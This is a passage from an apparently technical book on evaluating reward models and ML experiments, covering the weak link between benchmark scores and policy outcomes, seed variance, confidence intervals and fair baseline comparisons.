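The second reward model scores 23 points higher than the first on the benchmark and is 8 points better at choosing among responses, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while the first improved it by 6.1.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch in lineage and recommends starting the reward model and the policy from the same line of models. Both models here descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch comes only from the later training that produced Tulu and Llama Instruct. The larger table supports this explanation. With the same preference data and settings, switching the reward model's base from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the PPO result by 3 to 6 points. A mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The reward model trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from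 those used in PPO, did 1 to 2 points worse than the two trained on Tulu data.

Among the nine reward models that matched the policy in both respects, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the final policy's score. The reward models ranged from 49.8 to about 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark score did matter below 49.8. The three reward models trained on reversed preferences scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

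The correlation between benchmark and PPO scores therefore depends on which reward models a study includes. It is 0.72 over all 17 but −0.72 without the three bad ones, so someone could use the same experiments to argue that the benchmark predicts training success or that it predicts failure. The results support only the conclusion that a very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, and that above roughly 50 points other things matter more.

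The evidence for the lineage explanation comes from three reward models that share one mismatched base, Llama Instruct, because the team tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Some other property of reward models built on Llama Instruct could also be responsible, such as the scale of their scores, since larger rewards weaken the effect of PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. The team still found the gap when they repeated these runs with a smaller penalty, but a smaller penalty wouldn't correct for rewards that were already too large. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would be a more decisive test. If lineage is the cause, the reward models built on Llama Instruct should then produce the better policy.

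The Llama-based reward models also scored highest of the 17 on the original RewardBench, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the top model.

### Letting people judge the policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests how well reward models predict people's choices and recognize correct answers. To find out which PPE measures were useful, the team chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each labelled the same 128,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the team used DPO to train a separate policy on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous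 chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes.

The untrained policy had an Arena score of 1178. Five of the nine reward models produced policies that scored higher, between 1189 and 1216, and the other four produced policies that scored between 1172 and 1176. The 95% intervals were about 10 points either way. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, the best policy's lead of 38 points means people would prefer it to the untrained policy about 55% of the time.

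Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. RewardBench could still be useful for weeding out bad reward models, because the team picked all nine from near the top, and the PPO results above show how much that kind of selection can change a correlation.

PPE's own measures did much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Simple accuracy at predicting human preferences worked best. But with nine policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measures before finding the best. The best of 49 independent measures with no predictive value would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 on nine policies. PPE's measures overlap heavily, and accuracy is a natural choice, so luck probably contributed less to PPE's result. PPE also had an advantage because its human preference data, most of the training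 prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

In the experiment, DPO did not appear to need a reward model that shared the policy's lineage. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from a different model family, raised the Llama policy's score by 26 points, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B left it almost unchanged. DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled responses, whereas PPO keeps scoring new ones as the policy changes, which may give a mismatched reward model more chances to make the policy worse. PPE's accuracy score would not have predicted the PPO failures either, because the three Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments scored between 63.2 and 63.5 on its human preference test, level with the best of the matched models.

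### Newer results

More recent work also finds that accuracy predicts training results poorly, but offers other reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. Both trained the same Qwen3-8B policy. One of the resulting policies kept improving and the other collapsed, although the benchmark scores were almost identical:

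| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE human preferences | Right verdict, wrong reason (RewardBench 2) | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | 20.1% | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 | 36.7% | Collapsed |

The paper's explanation is in the fifth column, which gives the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons miss what makes the response better, such as praising bullet points when the real difference is empathy. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to produce bullet points. This is plausible, but two reward models differ in many ways, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which may have contributed. The measure also has a weakness, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' reasons agreed with them. On RewardBench 2, it gave wrong reasons for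 only 1.7% of its correct verdicts, the lowest share in the study.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, and points to how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer and longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable and gave better results on Arena-Hard. But in Frick and colleagues' experiment, the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

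These findings could mean that benchmarks should measure something closer to the intended use. Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark of personal preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results much better than other benchmarks do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) changes how a benchmark counts mistakes. Ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some do no harm in training and a few help. For example, a mistake about responses that the policy almost never writes is unlikely to affect it. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually made the scores correlate better with training results on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

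## What would make a reported gain credible

Teams can prevent most of the errors described so far before they publish, and several of the remedies take almost no extra work or compute. The table lists nine practices for papers that claim a new method beats a baseline. Its cost estimates assume that training takes much more compute than testing, which is usually true of reward models but less so of policies that write long answers.

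| Practice | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give every method the same tuning budget | The new method wins because the team searched harder for its settings | A full search for each baseline |
| Measure baselines again in the same code and check them against their official scores | A bad prompt, a length limit or a software fault lowers the baseline | Some evaluation time, plus the work of tracing any mismatch |
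| Use the same base model and data throughout | A better starting model passes for a better method | Retraining baselines whose published versions differ |
| Include the strongest simple baseline | Readers credit the whole method with a gain that one small part produces | One more method to tune |
| Train with fresh seeds once development is over | The headline score comes from a lucky run | Several more runs of each method |
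| Report every run | Readers can't tell how much selection took place | Almost nothing |
| Give a paired interval for the lead | A chance difference passes for a gain | Saving the result for each test item |
| Put absolute points beside any relative figure | A small gain sounds large | Nothing |
| Choose settings on data kept apart from the test | The team fits its method to the test items | A separate validation set |

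### Making the comparison fair

An equal tuning budget has to include the settings that all the methods share, not just those specific to each. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which simulated robots must complete tasks without breaking safety limits. On a block-pushing task, three methods scored between 25 and 34. Lowering one shared setting, PPO's limit on the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised all three scores to about 81 and put them ahead of a rival method, FOCOPS. The settings specific to each safety method affected the reward much less. A team that gave every method 20 trials but used them all to tune method-specific settings would have missed this improvement.

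Measuring both models in the same code removes many differences, but the code may still be wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset. The agent's average score was about 30.8% in one and about 23.1% in the other, and he had not found the cause when the book appeared. The agent ranked first among its rivals both times, so the comparison within each evaluation was still useful. But a team that took its own score from the first evaluation and the baseline's from the second would add about 7.7 points to its reported gain without improving its model. A team that ran only the second evaluation would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it compared its result with someone else's.

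Identical settings can also favour one model. In another of Verma's experiments, a trained 14-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points when it answered directly and always chose the most likely next token. When it reasoned first in thinking mode, it lost 23.6 points, averaged over four seeds. Both comparisons used the same settings for the two models. A paper has to state which mode people would use, or report both.

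Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling temperature and similar settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. This is fair as long as the team tunes on separate data. They also recommend publishing the prompts and model outputs, and distributing the evaluation software in a container, which preserves the exact version of every package. Published outputs are especially useful because anyone can score them again without a GPU, for example to check whether the scoring program missed some of the baseline's answers.

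### Where these practices come from

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best validation score a team should expect as its tuning budget grows from one setting to two and so on, as in the earlier example of methods A and B. They found published comparisons in which a different budget would have changed the winner.

The advice on repeated training owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). In it, Agarwal and colleagues criticized conclusions drawn from a handful of runs. They recommended reporting intervals that account for variation between runs, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean works well when a few extreme results would otherwise dominate an average over many tasks. But it would be a poor sole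 summary of an alignment method, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. In the GPT-2 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, that would hide most of the failed PPO runs.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is mainly about the test items. Besides paired comparisons, it recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs to detect a gain of a given size. Its intervals describe finished models, so they don't account for a lucky training run. The rules about matching code, base models and data have a less formal basis in the re-runs described earlier, where correcting one mismatch removed much of a published lead.

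The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist about their paper, which reviewers can see and which stays in the final version. Error bars are not compulsory. According to an undated copy of the instructions, *paper information checklist*, authors may answer "no" if they give a proper justification, such as that error bars would be "too computationally expensive". *Joint Reward Modeling* gives essentially this reason for leaving out full confidence intervals. Reviewers count the answers as one factor among several, so a "no" doesn't by itself get a paper rejected.

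This is a reasonable rule for a conference that also accepts work on very large models. It helps readers by making authors disclose that evidence is missing, but it doesn't provide that evidence. Lack of space is a weaker excuse, because the checklist and technical appendices don't count toward the page limit in the template for NeurIPS (2026), so authors can list every run and setting they tried.

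### Three seeds or twenty

Three runs per method is a common compromise, and Tomilin and colleagues tested it. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight robot tasks, then calculated how wide the 95% confidence intervals would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval extended above and below the mean score by 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it narrowed slowly. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped through most of the training, and the ranking of the methods was unclear. The team chose ten seeds for its main results.

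Part of this pattern would appear with almost any kind of model. A team with two or three runs has to estimate the spread from those same runs, so the interval must allow for error in that estimate. The table shows how far a 95% interval extends on each side, in standard deviations between runs, assuming normally distributed scores and, for one method's lead over another, equal spread in both.

| Runs of each method | One method's average | Lead of one method over another |
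|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The median standard deviation in the T5 reward-model experiment was 0.7 points. At that level, three runs of each method measure the lead to within about 1.6 points, and five runs measure it to within about 1.0. Twenty runs narrow this to about 0.4 but take four times as much compute as five.

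Three runs can also agree by luck. On two of the robot tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from all 20 because the first three runs scored alike. Even when scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from three runs is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. Occasional failures make this worse. If one training run in ten fails outright, three runs will include no failures 73% of the time, and the method will look dependable. With 20 runs, the equivalent figure is only 12%. Tomilin and colleagues found that agents on the hardest tasks sometimes learned nothing useful, which kept those intervals at about 30% of the mean even with 20 seeds.

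These were simulated robots, so the percentages don't apply to language models. Verma gives a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in his reinforcement-learning experiments. With that much variation, a team needs 16 runs of each method to detect a 5-point gain reliably, 44 for a 3-point gain and nearly 100 for a 2-point gain. If the standard deviation were 0.7 points, two or three runs of each would be enough for a 2-point gain. One fixed number of seeds therefore wouldn't suit every paper, since even ten would be too few for any of these gains in the first case and more than needed in the second.

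A team can repeat the baseline a few times to estimate the spread, and use that estimate to decide how many runs to do. It should fix that number before comparing the methods. If it tests for significance halfway through and again at the end, with the usual 5% threshold both times, its chance of a false positive rises to about 8%.

### Can one run vouch for itself?

Verma also describes an exception, a single-seed measurement of EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small model guess the next few tokens and a large model accept or reject them. The average number of accepted tokens varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and by only about 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures. Verma therefore put the uncertainty at about ±2 points and saw no need for a second seed.

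That is sound for this measurement, where the models were already trained and the seed affected only the generated text. The general principle Verma draws from it is too strong, though. He writes that stability within a trial can show that the variation between seeds must be small. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, use a standard identity that makes the problem clear. Let S be the measured score and θ the weights that a training run produces:

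$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = E\left[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid \theta)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(E[S \mid \theta]\right)$$

The first term is the evaluation noise for one trained model, averaged over possible models. The second is the variation between trained models. Changing the prompts, the temperature or the evaluation seed doesn't change the trained model θ, so it can't measure the second term.

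Suppose half of a method's training runs end at 88% accuracy and half at 92%, and repeated evaluations of any one model agree to within 0.2 points. Every model would easily pass Verma's test, but the standard deviation between runs would be 2 points, and a team that trained only once would see no sign of it.

Verma applies the principle more carefully than he states it. He accepts single seeds for speed measurements and for averages over many prompts, but not for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or for a claim that a method is stable across runs. He also rejects using the variation between checkpoints of one run to decide how many seeds to use.

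Zhan and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. They trained small networks 50 times for each combination of method, dataset and training-set size. In the worst case for one common method on a bike-rental dataset, a single result typically differed from the 50-run average by 94% of that average, and only about 6% of runs came within 10% of it. Each repeat also used a different sample of training data, so the seed wasn't the only cause. These networks had two hidden layers and predicted numbers, and the sharp peaks in variance disappeared when the team tried classification. A reward model's results are unlikely to vary this much, but a single run can't show how much they do vary.

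A paper can still rely on one run if it claims only that a particular finished model is good, which is enough for someone who wants to download it. Otherwise, it needs to borrow a standard deviation from repeated runs of a very similar setup and show that its lead over the baseline is large by comparison. With one run of each method, the lead needs to be about 2.8 standard deviations, before allowing for error from the test items. That is 2 points if the standard deviation is 0.7, and 14 points if it is 5.

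### A small ± that answers the wrong question

In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on images and video, much of it from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. They evaluated one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, three times on five tasks with different evaluation seeds, and the standard deviation was under half a point on each task. A small spread is expected here because the models always gave their most likely answer, which left little for the seed to change.

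They also used the bootstrap, with 10,000 draws, to estimate how much each score depended on the choice of test items. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.4 on event verification, a task with only 163 items in which the model judges whether a described event happens in a video. The standard deviation across evaluation seeds was 0.3 points, but the 95% interval from the test items was about ±7.6 points.

If a paper printed this score as "59.4 ± 0.3", a reader might think that a larger model from the same family was really better, because it scored 60.0, about two standard deviations higher. Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 64.1, and the 95% interval for its 4.7-point lead extends almost 11 points either way if the two models' errors are independent, although a lead of about 15 standard deviations would look conclusive. A paired comparison would probably narrow the interval.

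More evaluation seeds would not narrow these intervals, because the 163 items would stay the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise using at least ten evaluation seeds on small mathematics tests, but this also leaves the uncertainty from having few items unchanged.

Bhat and colleagues warn against using seed variance to compare models and call the choice of items the dominant source of uncertainty. They are right about finished models tested this way. But neither of their figures includes variation between training runs, which researchers would need to measure to support a claim about a training method. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals also leave out the effect of changing the prompt or sampling settings.

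### Whether repeated runs cost too much

The cost of computation, the usual objection to all this, is a fairly weak one for reward models. *Joint Reward Modeling* reports 40 to 50 GPU-hours for one training run, so five fresh runs of each of two such models would take at most 500 GPU-hours, or $1,500 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Many teams spend far more looking for good settings.

Teams could also free up runs for repeats by searching fewer settings. Suppose a team has 20 runs per method and the scores of different settings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 settings will score on average 1.87 points above the mean, and the best of 15 will score 1.74 above it. Stopping the search at 15 therefore lowers the expected best score by about 0.13 points and leaves five runs for repeats with new seeds. Those repeats are probably more useful than five more settings, unless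 the team cares more about reporting a high score than an accurate one.

The objection to repeating runs is much stronger when a single run occupies a large cluster for weeks. Tomilin and colleagues could easily run 20 seeds because a policy for one of their simulated robot tasks could be trained in 13 minutes, but nobody can reasonably demand 20 runs of a frontier model. One run is still no more informative when repeating it is impractical, so a team in this position should describe its result as the score of one model.

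Between these extremes, a team can repeat the experiment with smaller models. The T5 experiment gives some support for this, because the spread between reward models showed no clear trend from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Shrinking the training data is riskier. On one of the datasets used by Zhan and colleagues, variance for two of the four methods peaked at 500 training examples, so a pilot with 100 would have understated the variance at 500. The gain itself may also depend on scale, which a small experiment can't rule out.

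Repeating only the decisive comparison saves more runs. In a table of eight methods, five extra runs each for the new method and its strongest rival add up to ten, instead of 40 for the whole table. But it is hard to know which rival is strongest. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, a rival that is truly 1 point better than another will still score lower in about a quarter of single-run comparisons. So the team should repeat every rival that scored close to the top one, and shouldn't make precise claims about the rest. Zhan and colleagues similarly advise repeating runs where the variance is highest, but a team has to do some repeats to find out where that is.

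Another option is to reduce the spread between seeds. Verma found that results varied only about a third as much when training with weights compressed to 4 bits as when training at the usual precision. That cut the number of runs he needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. But the result then applies only to 4-bit training, and researchers without the compute for 56 runs may be unable to check whether the new method also helps at the usual precision.

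### The invented table, rewritten

The invented table had a baseline at 90, a new method at 92 and one training run for each. Suppose the team redoes the comparison properly, on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs. It starts both methods from the same base model and data, tries 20 settings for each, and picks each method's best setting on separate validation pairs. The baseline is the strongest simple method the team could find, and its score under the team's code matches the official one. The team then keeps everything else fixed, trains each method with five new seeds and reports all ten runs.

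Here are two invented outcomes. Both are consistent with the original table.

| | The claim holds up | The claim does not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five runs | 90.1, 90.6, 90.3, 90.9, 90.6 | 90.3, 92.1, 91.0, 91.9, 90.7 |
| New method, five runs | 91.8, 92.3, 92.0, 92.5, 91.9 | 91.0, 92.4, 90.6, 92.0, 91.5 |
| Average scores | 90.5 and 92.1 | 91.2 and 91.5 |
| Lead | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
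| Standard error from test items (paired) | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error from training runs | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.4 to 2.8 points | −1.2 to 1.8 points |
| Error reduction | 17% | 3% |

The intervals combine the two standard errors by adding their squares, as in the earlier formula for the variance of a lead.

In the first outcome, tuning the baseline raised its score by half a point, and the gain shrank from 2 points to 1.6. Every run of the new method beat every run of the baseline. The team can say that its method is better on this kind of test, although the true gain could be less than half a point. It can also mention the 17% reduction in errors, provided it reports the 1.6-point gain next to it.

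In the second outcome, most of the original 2-point gain came from a poorly tuned baseline. With proper tuning, the baseline averaged 1.2 points above its old score. The new method averaged half a point below its original 92, so that run had probably been a little lucky. Together, these changes reduce the gain to 0.3 points. A team that reported only the best run of each method could still show 92.4 against 92.1 and put the first number in bold.

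The new method could still be useful, since the interval extends to 1.8 points. Training more models would not settle the matter, because even with unlimited runs, the test items alone would leave an uncertainty of about ±1.2 points. If the lead stayed at 0.3 points, the benchmark would need more than 15,000 pairs to distinguish it from zero.
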